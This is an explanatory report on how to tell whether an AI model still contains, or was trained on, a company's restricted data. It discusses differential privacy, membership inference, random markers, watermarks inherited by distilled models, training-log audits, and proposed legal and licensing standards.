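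These legal objections matter less to the battery maker, which mainly wants to keep a fact secret. Differential privacy limits what the model reveals about the recipe, however the model words it, while copyright wouldn't protect the recipe at all.

### How well private models work

Getting clean data is the first practical obstacle. Cohen thinks checking tens of thousands of items for shared sources is feasible but expensive, and checking enough text to pre-train a large language model is hopeless. The battery collection is small enough to check. The contractor could start from a public model and use private training only for the reports. That would leave the public model's training data unprotected, but the battery maker has no stake in that data if its reports never leaked.

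Private training also makes models worse. When Google released VaultGemma in September 2025, it was the largest open model trained privately from the start, with about a billion weights. *VaultGemma* compares the model's scores with those of two ordinary models, one of similar size and one from 2019.

| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (TriviaQA) | 11.24 | 39.75 | 6.00 |
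| Easier science questions (ARC-E) | 51.78 | 71.34 | 51.10 |
| Choosing how a passage continues (HellaSwag) | 39.09 | 61.04 | 47.91 |

Google says VaultGemma is comparable in usefulness to ordinary models from about five years earlier. That is a little generous, since GPT-2 was six years old by then and clearly beat VaultGemma on the last test. But the privacy protection worked as intended. Google tested about a million training samples and detected no memorization, even counting near-matches, while every ordinary Gemma model had memorized some text.

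More recently, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) found in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* that private models make more false statements than non-private ones, rather than simply leaving out facts they failed to learn. The noise spreads probability over more possible words, including wrong ones. When VaultGemma wrote encyclopedia articles about AI, 43.2 percent of its claims were correct, compared with 51.9 percent for Gemma 3 1B. A private battery model might therefore name the wrong additive instead of giving no answer.

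Ramesh and colleagues also fine-tuned an older model, GPT-J, on 20,355 Wikipedia articles, about as many documents as the battery maker has reports. They then had it write about AI products too recent for its original training data. Before fine-tuning, 32.9 percent of its claims were correct. Ordinary fine-tuning raised this to 37.7 percent, while private fine-tuning gave 33.8 percent with ε = 16 and 31.6 percent with ε = 8. The small gain at ε = 16 came with almost no formal protection. Because e^16 is about 8.9 million, the bound for a one-in-a-million secret exceeds 100 percent even if the secret appears only once. At ε = 8, the bound is about 0.3 percent, but the model had learned nothing measurable about these products.

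In another experiment, they taught GPT-2 invented facts over 15 passes through the data. Without private training, it learned facts that appeared once per pass. With ε of 13 or less, it failed to learn even those that appeared 60 times per pass. This result probably overstates the difficulty for larger collections, because there were only 580 examples per pass and private training works better with large batches. VaultGemma used about 518,000 sequences for each update. The battery maker's whole collection would fill only about 60,000 sequences of that length, so the contractor would still have to accept more noise or a weaker guarantee.

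Cohen is more optimistic and writes that private fine-tuning can work well with tens of thousands of examples. Both views may be right for different tasks. A model learning a few broad patterns, such as the charging rule, needs much less from each record than one remembering thousands of separate facts. Google is also promoting private fine-tuning for company data. In a June 2026 talk, *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice*, Amer Sinha presented a complete process for privately fine-tuning Gemma models on a company's own records.

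## How could an outsider check what a model was trained on or still contains?

Google could vouch for VaultGemma's privacy guarantee because it had run the training itself. The battery maker didn't train the contractor's models, so it has to test them from outside or get access to the contractor's records. It can learn the least if it can only query the models, more if it has their weights, and the most if it can see how the contractor trained them.

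When an outsider can only ask a model questions, the most convincing evidence is a long extract of its training text. If a model reproduces two sentences of a confidential report, coincidence can hardly explain it, and the Munich court reasoned similarly about GEMA's song lyrics. But most training text never comes out word for word, so researchers have also developed tests for less direct evidence.

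### Testing for a single document

*Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) described the basic form of membership inference, which needs only the record in question and the ability to query the model. For a language model, the simplest method is to measure the model's average error on the text and, if the error is low, guess that the model trained on it.

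Testing for low error wrongly flags ordinary sentences, which have a low error in any model. A refinement called Zlib divides the error by the text's size after compression with a standard program. The text then looks like training data only if the model predicts it better than expected for text that compresses that well.

In stronger attacks, the outsider trains reference models for comparison, some with the document and some without it. Suppose the error on the recipe report averages 2.0 in models trained with it and 2.4 in models trained without it, and both groups follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.2. If the contractor's model has an error of 2.05, the first curve is about 4.5 times as high as the second at that point, so this error is about 4.5 times as likely if the model was trained on the report than if it wasn't.

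Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 reference models to test how well membership inference works. On the usual scale, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the attack never reached 0.7 under typical training conditions. It scored 0.699 against a model with 85 million weights and 0.553 against one with about a billion. The attack worked better when training data was repeated. Against a smaller model, it scored 0.620 after one pass through the data and 0.744 when the model instead made two passes through half as much data. A contractor that makes ten passes through the battery reports is probably more exposed than these scores suggest.

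*OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) is the most careful recent comparison. It tested 18 attacks on OLMo 2 models, whose training data is public. The best scored 0.68 on average, meaning it ranked a training text above a similar outside text only about two times in three. Zlib, one of the oldest and simplest methods, did as well as any of the newer ones. Results varied widely by kind of text. Zlib scored 0.99 on a collection of school mathematics problems against the largest model, while most attacks did little better than guessing on ordinary web pages. The number of copies in the training data didn't explain this difference. Battery reports that follow a standard format might be more like the mathematics problems, but nobody has tested that.

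*Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) offers two possible reasons for the attacks' weak results. A huge model that sees each text about once may keep little trace of it. The training data also overlaps so much with other text that it is unclear which texts count as outside it.

### When the test detects the date

Many earlier studies reported much better scores, but their comparisons were flawed. A common benchmark used Wikipedia articles from before 2017 as the training texts and articles from after 2023 as the outside texts. A program can separate the two by looking for recent events, without consulting the model. *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (2024) describes this problem and subtler ones, such as small differences in how researchers collected the two sets. *SoK* (2024), a review of the field, analysed test sets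 that researchers had put together after a model's release and found strong differences of this kind in all of them.

The battery maker could make the same mistake by comparing the model's error on reports the company lent in 2024 with its error on reports the company wrote in 2026. The newer reports may describe a new type of cell and use a new template, in which case a model trained on neither set would also have a higher error on them.

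Shi and colleagues measured how much matching matters by rerunning the attacks on texts not matched for date, quality and vocabulary. Scores changed by up to 0.42. On mathematical web pages, the mismatch raised the simple error test's score by 0.29 and lowered Zlib's by 0.31, so a bad comparison can hide training as well as suggest it. They also tested whether a program that only counts words, with no access to the model, could tell the two sets of texts apart. If the sets are well matched, it should not be able to, and any examiner could run the same check.

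Even a well-matched test can point to the wrong document. Rezaei and Liu (2022) found in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks* that these attacks often flag texts that only resemble a training text. They imagine an auditor presenting such a result to a jury, and the accused company replying with a list of similar documents that the same test wrongly flags. This reply would help the contractor a great deal if the similar documents were published articles, but not much if they were also the battery maker's confidential reports.

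### Markers drawn at random

*Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) argues that a convincing test of whether a model was trained on a document needs a known false-positive rate, which is the chance that the test would flag a model that wasn't. Measuring that rate means training models without the document, and an outsider can't do this for ChatGPT because its training data is secret and retraining it would cost too much.

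Testing other documents instead doesn't solve the problem. In their example, J. K. Rowling picks her hero's name at random from a list that also includes Leo Osborne, and a developer removes every extract of her books from its training data. The model will still assign a higher probability to the real text than to a version about Leo Osborne, because the training data still includes Wikipedia and fan pages that mention Harry Potter. Comparing the two versions would wrongly suggest that the model was trained on the books.

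This argument is strong for large commercial models but weaker for the contractor's model. If a court obtained the contractor's pre-trained weights and settings, an expert could fine-tune dozens of models with and without the recipe report and measure the false-positive rate directly. The reports are also confidential, so there are no fan pages about them.

An owner that plans ahead can avoid the problem. Before lending the reports, the battery maker writes a list of 1,000 random strings, draws one by lot, and prints it in the reports. Later it measures the suspect model's error on all 1,000 strings. If the model never trained on the reports, nothing distinguishes the chosen string from the other 999, so it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of having the lowest error. More generally, the chance that it ranks among the k lowest of N strings is at most k/N, so a place in the lowest ten would be evidence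 at the 1 percent level. The examiner doesn't need to know anything else about the training data, because the random draw determines the odds.

The calculation holds only if the string was drawn at random and didn't influence other text the model might have seen. Zhang and colleagues suggest hiding a string in a web page's code, where few people would read it, or giving each news article a random nine-digit number. The battery maker should also leave the list and the result of the draw with a third party beforehand. Otherwise the contractor could say the battery maker chose the string after seeing how the model ranked the strings on the list.

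A low rank for the marker is poor evidence that the contractor left the reports out. The model may not retain a string it saw once, and a contractor that cleans its data may delete anything that looks random. The student model would probably not learn the marker either, because the teacher is unlikely to include it in answers about batteries.

### Testing the whole collection

Weak evidence about each document can add up to strong evidence about a collection. Suppose each of 200 reports carries a marker drawn from its own list. If the model never trained on the reports, about 100 of the markers should rank in the top half of their lists. Chance alone would put 120 or more there only about 0.3 percent of the time.

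*LLM Dataset Inference* (2024) applies this idea to ordinary text. It combines the scores from many membership attacks, learns which are most informative for the data in question, and then tests whether the suspect documents as a group score differently from documents the developer never had. With 1,000 texts, the method could tell Pythia 12B's training data from held-out data in every part of the collection tested. The chance of a result at least that strong if the model had not been trained on the suspect texts was always below 10 percent. That is encouraging for research, but using 10 percent as the cut-off for accusations could wrongly accuse up to one innocent developer in ten. *Excess Separability* (2026), discussing this method, describes the membership of an individual document as "close to undetectable" and testing a whole dataset as much easier.

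The method requires comparable documents that the developer never saw. Zhang and colleagues point out that an author's unpublished drafts don't qualify, because they differ from the final version and because other people may have quoted the final version. A company lending confidential data can more easily provide such documents. If the battery maker had 22,000 reports, it could withhold 2,000 at random. These would match the other 20,000 in date, style and subject, and nobody would have quoted either set.

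### How many accusations are false

Suppose an investigator tests 1,000 models, 50 of which were trained on a certain dataset. The test flags 40 percent of those 50 and wrongly flags 1 percent of the other 950. That gives 20 correct accusations and about 9.5 false ones, so roughly a third of the accusations are wrong. If only five of the models had been trained on the dataset, there would be two correct accusations and about ten false ones.

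The probability that an accused developer is guilty depends on the other evidence as well as the test, so a false-positive rate of 1 percent doesn't mean the developer is 99 percent likely to be guilty. Suppose a judge already thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the contractor trained on the reports, because the contractor had them and needed them. A positive result from the same test raises that probability to about 98 percent. Someone who scans a thousand strangers' models should set a much lower limit on the false-positive rate than someone who tests one contractor.

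A negative result changes the probability much less. In the example, about 970 models test negative and 30 of them used the data, so a negative result lowers the chance that a model used it from 5 percent to about 3 percent.

### Watermarks that reach a student

A company that suspects a rival of distilling its chatbot has an advantage over the battery maker, because it controls the text the rival trained on. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) explains that new Claude models mark their text to comply with the EU AI Act. A model often chooses between equally good words, such as "overcast" and "grey". The watermark bases that choice on a secret key and the few preceding words instead of an ordinary random number. Readers don't notice the watermark, but anyone with the key can check whether the word choices match it. The watermark is sparse where the wording has to be exact,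 as in code or a quantity in a recipe. Anthropic warns that it may also be unreliable on some older models if a customer changes the sampling settings.

A student model trained on a teacher's watermarked text can inherit a faint version of the watermark. *Watermark Basins* (Chang, Elsahar and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to detect it using only the student's answers. The method takes a small model that has never trained on the watermarked text and calculates how its weights would have to change to make a given set of answers more probable. It does this for the suspected student's answers, for the teacher's answers written with the real watermark key, and for the teacher's answers written with each of 999 decoy keys. It then removes the changes that answers from unwatermarked models also produce, and checks which key's direction of change is closest to the suspected student's. If that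 student never trained on the teacher's text, the real key has a 1 in 1,000 chance of coming first.

The experiment used 1,200 distilled student models for each version of the watermark. At a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent, the test detected 79 percent of the students when the watermark depended on one preceding token and 45 percent when it depended on three. The best earlier method detected 29 percent and 1.3 percent, respectively.

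The examiner has to ask about the right subject. The table shows how many student models the test detected, at a false-positive rate of 1 percent, after the researchers distilled them on one collection of mathematics problems. These results are for the harder, three-token watermark.

| Questions used in the test | Students caught |
|---|---|
| Same mathematics collection | 83% |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 38% |
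| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 10% |
| Programming | 4% |
| General chat | 1% |

The test also did no better than chance when 10 percent or less of the student's training text carried the watermark, so a company could avoid detection by mixing a rival's answers with plenty of its own data.

Chang and colleagues' results cast doubt on their claim that a distiller can evade the test only by giving up the ability it wanted to copy. When they trained students further on unwatermarked reasoning text, the test identified only 3 percent of them at a false-positive rate of 5 percent, which is no better than chance, while the students' mathematics scores rose by 4.8 points. A detector that used both the weights and the original training text still identified 92 percent, which shows that the trace remained in the weights. Rounding the weights to 8 bits did little to hide the watermark, as did further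 reinforcement learning.

None of this helps the battery maker directly. The contractor wrote the teacher's answers, so only the contractor could have watermarked them, and it has no reason to help prove that its student came from its teacher.

### Finding the teacher without a watermark

Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, identify the teacher of a model suspected of distillation by comparing that model with an earlier version of itself. They collect answers from several possible teachers and measure how much better the suspected model predicts each teacher's answers than the earlier version did.

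Suppose the average error on teacher A's answers fell from 1.2 to 0.9 between the two versions, while the error on teacher B's fell from 0.8 to 0.75. A is the more likely teacher because the error on its answers fell more. The suspect still predicts B's answers better, but only because B writes more predictably.

This method picked the right teacher for all 19 students the researchers had distilled themselves, and for seven public models trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. But those tests assumed the true teacher was among the candidates. When the method also had to decide whether any candidate was the teacher, it detected 13 of the 19. The researchers then removed the true teacher from the list, so that any match would be false. The method produced no false matches when they had set the threshold using other students of the same teacher, and 5 out of 19 when they had not. A false-positive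 rate near a quarter would make the method useless for screening, though 19 cases are too few to estimate the rate well.

The method also needs the suspect model's token probabilities and the teacher model's full reasoning. When the researchers used only DeepSeek-R1's final answers, the method failed on all seven public models. This is a serious limitation because many companies now hide their models' reasoning from customers. One of the researchers works at OpenAI, which has accused DeepSeek of distilling its models.

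Some models send each token to a few of their many sub-networks, called experts. *Leave It to the Experts* (2025) uses these routing patterns as a signature. When the teacher and student are both closed, it trains stand-in models to imitate them. It reports 100 percent accuracy, but all the students in that test were versions of one small model, so the result may not carry over to other models.

*Knowledge Distillation Detection for Open-weights Models* (2025) presents another approach, for students whose weights are public. It doesn't require the teacher's weights or the training data. The battery maker could use a test of this kind if the contractor published the student's weights and the battery maker could still query the teacher.

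### Tracing fine-tuned copies

If another company downloaded the contractor's teacher and fine-tuned it, the connection would be easier to prove, because an examiner with both files could compare the weights directly. Ordinary fine-tuning changes weights only slightly, while two models that started from different random weights have no reason to match weight by weight. This comparison doesn't work for a student that started from its own random weights, even if it learned everything from the teacher.

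*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) shows how to trace a fine-tuned copy of a model without access to the copy's weights. Models memorize text from late in training slightly better than text from early in training. Developers normally shuffle their training data, so the order is random and an unrelated model's probabilities can't depend on it. If a suspect model assigns higher probability to the later texts in the owner's training run than to the earlier ones, it probably descends from the owner's model.

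The effect on each text is tiny, but it adds up over many thousands of texts. The researchers tested more than 40 fine-tuned versions of public models, and in all but six cases the odds of seeing such a strong pattern by chance were at most 1 in 100 million. The copies that best escaped detection had also become much worse at predicting text. The method also exposed an error in a model's documentation. Pythia 2.8B "deduped", which many researchers use, had apparently trained on the version of its dataset that still contained duplicates.

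The owner needs a record of its own training order to run this test, so the contractor could use it on someone else's model but the battery maker couldn't. The test also shows only that one model descends from another, not what data went into the original. Genmod, a tool for exploring the family trees of published models, has this second limit too. CNIL's *AI* (2026) says the French regulator updated the tool in August.

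### Re-running the training

An examiner who has the contractor's records can check the training itself. In the two-weight battery model, the first report moved the weights from 0 and 500 to 8 and 508. Anyone who has the report, the starting weights and the update rule can repeat the calculation. If the report is missing from the contractor's log, repeating the calculation with the logged data will not produce the new weights.

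The same approach works for a large model if the developer saves the weights at regular intervals and logs the data used between saves. The examiner re-runs a random sample of the training segments between saves. Suppose there are 100 segments and the contractor falsified the log for five. An examiner who re-runs 20 will miss all five about 32 percent of the time, and one who re-runs 50 will miss them about 3 percent of the time. If the contractor used the reports in only one segment, an examiner who re-runs 50 would still miss it half the time.

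Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, developed two ways to make such checks harder to cheat. First, the developer commits in advance to the random seed, the number from which software generates all the random choices in training, so it can't later search for choices that make a false log look right. Second, a model briefly does unusually well on data it has just seen, so the battery maker could look for a dip in the error on its own reports at each saved set of weights. This takes much less computation than re-running everything. In experiments, these checks caught a wide range of attempted deceptions, including all the attacks known from earlier research.

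A complete log could show that the contractor made a model without the reports, which no number of failed extractions can do. But the log must start from weights that the examiner trusts, such as a model anyone can download, since the contractor could otherwise have trained on the reports before the log began. The student's log would also be misleading by itself, because it would list 100,000 answers about batteries and no reports. The examiner would need to ask which model wrote the answers and inspect that model's log too.

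### Who has to prove it

Under the GDPR, the developer has to document why its model is anonymous, and the French regulator, CNIL, is building software to help. *PANAME* (2025) announced the project, which CNIL is running with France's cybersecurity agency, a government centre for digital expertise, and a research programme led by the computer-science institute Inria. Researchers have published many attacks, but companies often find the code hard to use, and there is no common standard for testing. PANAME is meant to combine extraction and membership tests in one library that is at least partly open source.

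According to CNIL's *Appel à manifestation d’intérêt (AMI)* (2026), companies and public bodies could volunteer to try the library from April 2026, and the partners planned to publish it in the autumn. Volunteers state on the application form whether they can supply reference models, which the strongest attacks need. A developer can train these far more easily than an outsider, so it makes sense for the developer to run the tests. The regulator still has to make sure the developer chose demanding tests.

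In a US civil lawsuit, the side that sues normally has to show that its account is more likely true than not, so the battery maker would have to prove that the contractor used the reports. US courts also let each side demand relevant documents from the other, a process called discovery, but a weak complaint may be dismissed before discovery begins. xAI's case against OpenAI ended because xAI's complaint had no specific facts about use. A marker that ranks first out of 1,000 would be such a fact, and it might help the battery maker most by giving it access to better evidence through discovery.

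Discovery could then supply the training logs, the saved weights and the answers the contractor used for distillation. The battery maker should ask for these by name, since in September 2026 a US appeals court struck down a vaguer order to search a defendant's computers. The court can penalize the contractor if it deletes its logs once it expects a lawsuit. German courts offer nothing as broad as US discovery, so evidence from a model's outputs matters more there.

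An outsider would need discovery more for the charging rule than for the recipe, because the model's answers alone can't show where it learned the rule. The contractor's logs would show whether the model had trained on the reports, and an expert with the saved weights could retrain it without the reports to see whether its advice changed.

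## What could a workable standard say?

Even with the contractor's logs and weights in evidence, a court needs a rule to interpret them. The source, content, counterfactual and substitution tests can each supply one, but they often lead to different conclusions about the same model.

### Five models and four tests

Suppose the contractor has made five models:

- the teacher, fine-tuned on all 20,000 reports, which has memorized the recipe
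- a student distilled from the teacher with the openings of the reports as prompts
- a student distilled from the teacher with prompts unrelated to batteries, such as school mathematics questions
- a copy of the teacher that has been through an unlearning method aimed at all the reports
- a model fine-tuned from the same pre-trained weights on published battery research alone

Suppose also that the battery maker licenses its reports to other companies, so it could lose customers to a model. In the table, "yes" means the model still counts as holding the battery maker's data under that test.

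| Item | Model | Source | Content | Counterfactual | Substitution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipe | Trained on the reports | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Recipe | Distilled, reports as prompts | Yes | Disputed | Disputed | Disputed |
| Recipe | Distilled, unrelated prompts | Disputed | No | Disputed | No |
| Recipe | Unlearned | Yes | Disputed | Disputed | No |
| Recipe | Retrained without the reports | No | No | No | No |
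| Charging rule | Trained on the reports | Yes | Disputed | Disputed | Yes |
| Charging rule | Distilled, reports as prompts | Yes | Disputed | Disputed | Yes |
| Charging rule | Distilled, unrelated prompts | Disputed | No | Disputed | No |
| Charging rule | Unlearned | Yes | Disputed | Disputed | Disputed |
| Charging rule | Retrained without the reports | No | Disputed | No | Yes |

The contractor's actual student, which learned from answers to 100,000 battery questions, falls between the two students in the table. It probably lacks the recipe, like the student trained on unrelated prompts, but it has the charging rule.

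### Why the verdicts differ

The result of the source test is in dispute only for the student with unrelated prompts. A ban on using the reports might not cover that student, but a ban on models derived from them "in part" would. The wider ban has no cutoff. If each new model takes 1 percent of its training text from the model before it, then after three steps only about a millionth of the text traces back to the teacher, and the ban still applies in full. It also gives the contractor no reason to unlearn anything, since the ban would cover the model either way.

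For the recipe, all three disputes about the student prompted with the reports depend on whether it memorized the teacher's completion of the report. Borkar and colleagues' students seldom memorized such text, but extra training passes through the answers could make memorization more common.

The unlearned model is in dispute because one competent examiner might prompt it as delivered and find nothing, while another might first round its weights or fine-tune it and get the recipe. Examiners could disagree in the same way when comparing it with a model made without the reports.

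Thorough content testing also takes a lot of computing time. Lemley and Cooper note that testing about 0.1 percent of the books in Books3 on Llama models took more than a year of GPU time. At that rate, testing the whole collection would take over a thousand years of GPU time, and Books3 is only a small part of what those models trained on.

The result of the content test for the charging rule depends on what the examiner looks for. An examiner who searches for pieces of the reports will miss the rule, but searching for the rule itself may also implicate the developer whose model never used the reports.

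The counterfactual test avoids that mistake, but its result depends on the comparison model. The battery maker would choose a model trained on no battery research, which makes the reports look responsible for the whole rule, while the contractor would choose one trained on everything published. If the model trained on published research only recommends slow charging, and the teacher gives the best current at each temperature, the reports supplied the extra precision.

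To test the student with unrelated prompts, the examiner would also need a comparison student. Exam answers and some mathematical skill have passed between models through unrelated material, but no experiment has shown a text as long as the recipe passing this way. The contractor can make these comparison models with fairly little compute because it used the reports only in fine-tuning. A developer that used restricted data in pre-training might have to repeat the entire training run, perhaps once for each owner who complained.

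The substitution test has the opposite weakness. The model retrained on published research may be good enough to take the battery maker's customers, and the test would catch it even though its developer did nothing wrong. Unlearning creates a dispute here because it might remove the reports' wording but leave the charging advice just as good. The test can also miss serious leaks, because a model that recites patients' records might compete with nobody.

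### Licences that set models free

Some standard data licences already define when a trained model no longer counts as the data. Microsoft published one in 2019, the *Open Use of Data Agreement v1.0* (New, *When Is it Okay to Use Data for AI?*, 2019; licence text reproduced in the SPDX licence catalogue). It treats a trained model as a "Result", separate from the data, if the model includes no more than a "de minimis" (trivially small) portion of the data. *CDLA Permissive 1.0*, another standard licence, has a similar condition. Its successor, the *Community Data License Agreement Permissive 2.0* (also in SPDX), leaves the condition out of the definition, so even a model that reproduced the entire dataset would be a result.

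A limit on the portion of the data that a model may contain would protect secrets poorly. The battery maker's reports contain about 40 million words and the recipe 200, so a model that reproduces the recipe perfectly might contain only one part in 200,000 of the data. The limit would exempt that model from the restrictions, even though it is the one that worries the battery maker most. A better condition would apply to each protected item, as the European Data Protection Board's test of anonymity applies to each person.

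ContentX (2026), a small data vendor, combines two tests in its licence. Customers own the models they train if nobody can readily reconstruct the data from those models, but they may not use the data to build a competing data product or service. The teacher would fail the first test because of the recipe. Without the recipe it might pass, in which case the contractor could use it internally but not sell it as a replacement for the reports. The ban covers only products made with the licensed data, so it doesn't affect competitors who work without that data. The published terms still have blanks for the company's address, so they are better evidence of how to draft such a rule than of how well it works.

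### A proposal for derived data

The American Law Institute and European Law Institute's *Principles for a Data Economy* (2023), adopted in 2021 as guidance for courts, legislators and companies, go further. They cover anything a company derives from restricted data. In the European Law Institute's text, the law or contract that protects the original data determines whether the restrictions also apply to the derived data. If the answer is unclear, a court should consider whether someone could reconstruct the original by reasonable steps, and how much risk the derived data poses to the protected party compared with the original.

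The American Law Institute and European Law Institute's *ALI ELI Principles for a Data Economy Final Council Draft* (2021) includes an example close to the battery case. A manufacturer gives performance data from its machines to a supplier, which may not disclose "the data". The supplier uses the data to work out how accurate such measurements are in general. Whether the supplier may disclose that finding depends on how a court interprets the contract. If the contract does not address the question, the supplier may disclose the finding as long as doing so would cause the manufacturer no relevant harm.

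In the case of the charging rule, this approach would probably favour the battery maker. Nobody can reconstruct 20,000 reports from the rule, but giving it to competitors could do almost as much damage as giving them the reports. The model trained on published research would be unrestricted, because the principles cover only what someone derives from the protected data. The difficult question is what counts as "relevant" harm. If every lost sale counts, the principles would protect nearly any useful pattern.

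### Judging models only by what they output

Lemley and Cooper would prefer to move copyright law in the other direction by deleting the word "reproduced" from the US statute's definition of a fixed work. A model's weights would then not be a copy, but an infringing output still would be. Without a new statute, courts could extend earlier rulings that a few seconds of video held in a computer's memory during streaming are not a copy. Lemley and Cooper admit the analogy is imperfect, since weights last much longer.

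Haviv and colleagues think the law needs no such change. Lemley and Cooper sympathize with the policy but doubt that it is current law, because courts have protected letters that nobody had communicated to the public.

*GPL2 kernel source as an MIT-licensed model* argues against an output-only rule with a working example. A programmer trained a 5-million-weight model to memorize the copyleft-licensed source code of the 1994 Linux kernel, then released the weights under the permissive MIT licence. The release complied with a draft definition of open-source AI. The programmer asks whether any encoding of a work should let someone escape its licence. Under an output-only rule, publishing those weights would not itself make a copy, so the copyright owner would have to pursue the people who ran the model or persuade a court to hold the publisher responsible for what they did.

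This is an extreme case, and a rule could exclude models built to store a work. But the objection is strong for trade secrets. Once the teacher's weights are public, the battery maker gains little from a right to complain about each output that contains the recipe.

### Combining the parts

A standard could apply the tests in sequence instead of choosing one. The combination below is an inference from the proposals and experiments, and nobody has tried it as a whole.

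A workable standard would start by presuming that a model trained on restricted data keeps the data's status until the developer shows otherwise. PhysioNet's terms for hospital records rest on a similar assumption, and the two law institutes would require anyone who processes restricted data to find out which duties apply to the result. A formal presumption goes further than both. The burden would fall on the developer because the developer has the logs and weights, while the owner often has only the model's answers. The owner would still have to show that the developer trained on the data, so the presumption would not help someone who only suspects it.

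The developer could then have the model released from the restrictions by providing evidence that the standard specifies in advance. Microsoft's and ContentX's licences both make release depend on what the model contains, but neither sets out how to test that. The unlearning experiments suggest testing the model as delivered, after fine-tuning and after rounding. The reports hold as much text as 400 long novels, so the battery maker should list the most important items and give the list to a neutral examiner.

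The standard also needs to limit how hard the examiner tries to extract the secret, and that limit could depend on what it would cost to get the secret honestly. Suppose a laboratory could identify the recipe from a purchased battery for $50,000, and each attempt to extract it from the model costs a tenth of a cent. Fifty million attempts would cost as much as the laboratory analysis, so a sensible thief would stop there. To keep the thief's overall chance of success below 5 percent, each attempt must have less than a one-in-a-billion chance of producing the recipe. An examiner with the model's weights can calculate this chance for a given prompt and a given wording of the recipe, without running the model 50 million times. Other prompts and paraphrases need their own checks.

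More dangerous data would need stricter evidence. The two institutes' draft gives the example of a credit-rating company, which must take much more care with its customers' data than with data from its office heating system, because restrictions are more likely to apply and mistakes could do more harm. The limit of $50,000 makes sense for a battery recipe, but not for instructions that would help someone make a pathogen, because the possible damage far exceeds the cost of finding the information. For some data, there may be no extraction test good enough to justify release.

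The standard needs a different way to lift the restriction for the charging rule, because a useful battery model will reveal the rule when asked and so can never pass an extraction test for it. The standard could borrow the time limit that courts put on trade-secret bans. If honest research would have taken three years to find the rule, the rule would no longer make the model restricted three years after the contractor received the reports. The parties should agree on the period in their contract, because it is hard to estimate afterwards. The recipe would stay restricted for as long as it remained secret and the model could reveal it. A time limit would not suit medical records, because their privacy doesn't depend on what competitors could discover.

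A limit would also answer part of the objection in *Shadow Derivatives* to contracts that lock up learning. McCabe would have courts ask three questions before enforcing one:

1. Does it give one side exclusive control over learning that intellectual property law leaves free?
2. Could the other side see and value what it was giving up?
3. Would enforcing the contract undermine copyright's refusal to protect systems and methods?

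He aims these questions at AI vendors, but they apply equally to a data owner that claims every pattern in its data forever. The second question favours the battery maker because the contractor knew what it was borrowing. The third is easier to answer in the battery maker's favour if the restriction ends after three years.

### Records, students and mistakes

A developer that wants to rebut the presumption needs training records. Cohen proposes a copyright policy that depends on similar evidence. Under it, a model's provider should pay for a user's accidental infringement if the copied work appeared too often in the training data. Experts for both sides could examine the data and count how often the work appeared. AI companies' current promises to cover such costs often exclude users who changed the output or combined it with other products, which can lead to complicated disputes about who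 did what. Cohen's policy is demanding, however, because it assumes that developers train with differential privacy and carefully remove duplicates from the data.

The contractor could return the reports and still keep records of the training. It would record the order in which training used the reports and keep a hash of each one, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. The battery maker would keep the reports. An examiner with the records and the reports could confirm which files went into the model and re-run parts of the training. If the contractor kept no such records, the presumption would stand.

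Existing licences differ on whether their terms extend to student models. Under Microsoft's *Data Use Agreement for Open AI Model Development*, the recipient deletes the data when the agreement ends and publishes the model as open source, and the data owner has no rights in models that others develop from it. By contrast, the Stable Diffusion licence (CompVis, 2022) extends to any model made by transferring patterns from the original's weights or outputs so that the new model performs similarly, which explicitly includes distillation. This clause protects the model's licence terms rather than its training data, but the same wording could extend data restrictions from a teacher model to its students.

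Such clauses are controversial among open-source developers. A reviewer for the Open Source Initiative asked for wider comment on one that appeared in three proposed licences, and *Output derivatives clause* (Moming, 2025) is a reply to that request.

A middle course would presume that a student model is restricted if its teacher is, but release the student if evidence about the student itself justified it. The recipe's restrictions could then be lifted from the contractor's student while they stayed on the teacher. If the teacher was released because of a proof, such as a proof of differential privacy, its students would need no further tests, provided nobody used the reports again. If the teacher was released only because attacks on it had failed, the examiner should still test the students, because some attacks work better on a student than on its teacher.

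Someone who downloads the student in good faith needs protection too. Under the two institutes' principles, a later recipient generally acts wrongfully only if it knew of the earlier wrongdoing or failed to make reasonable enquiries. A recipient that learns of the wrongdoing afterwards may keep using the data if its reliance on the data clearly outweighs the owner's interests.

The principles also treat wrongful processing more flexibly than a deletion order would. A company that processed data wrongfully must normally undo the result, even if the result would otherwise be free of restrictions. If that is impossible or would destroy an unreasonable amount of value, the company may pay instead, possibly with limits on further use. A court would consider whether the company knew it was acting wrongfully, how much it invested and how much the original data contributed. A rich developer could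 treat the payment as a price for taking data without permission, so knowing misuse should count heavily against allowing payment.

Under the principles, a small breach would not disqualify the whole of a large dataset if the developer took reasonable care and the breach was unlikely to cause material harm. Including one technician's name might meet those conditions, but including the recipe would not, however small a part of the data it is.

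### Who would gain and who would lose

Data owners would gain most from the presumption, because they would no longer have to prove what a model retained. In exchange, they would lose the permanent control that a strict source test gives them over patterns. The battery maker could keep its recipe secret for decades but would have to accept competition over charging after three years.

AI vendors that learn from their customers' data would face new burdens. In McCabe's example of the bank, the fraud-detection company would have to show that its improved model revealed none of the bank's transactions, and might have to wait before selling it to competitors. It could avoid the wait by getting the bank's consent, but a standard clause about "improvements" should not be enough. McCabe acknowledges the objection that closer scrutiny makes contracts less predictable, and replies that courts already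 refuse to enforce some unfair terms without disrupting contract law. Customers could also be worse off, since each benefits when a vendor learns from the others.

Large developers could afford to keep records and train comparison models more easily than small ones could. A standard that required a comparison model for every claim would favour the companies that already have the most computing power.

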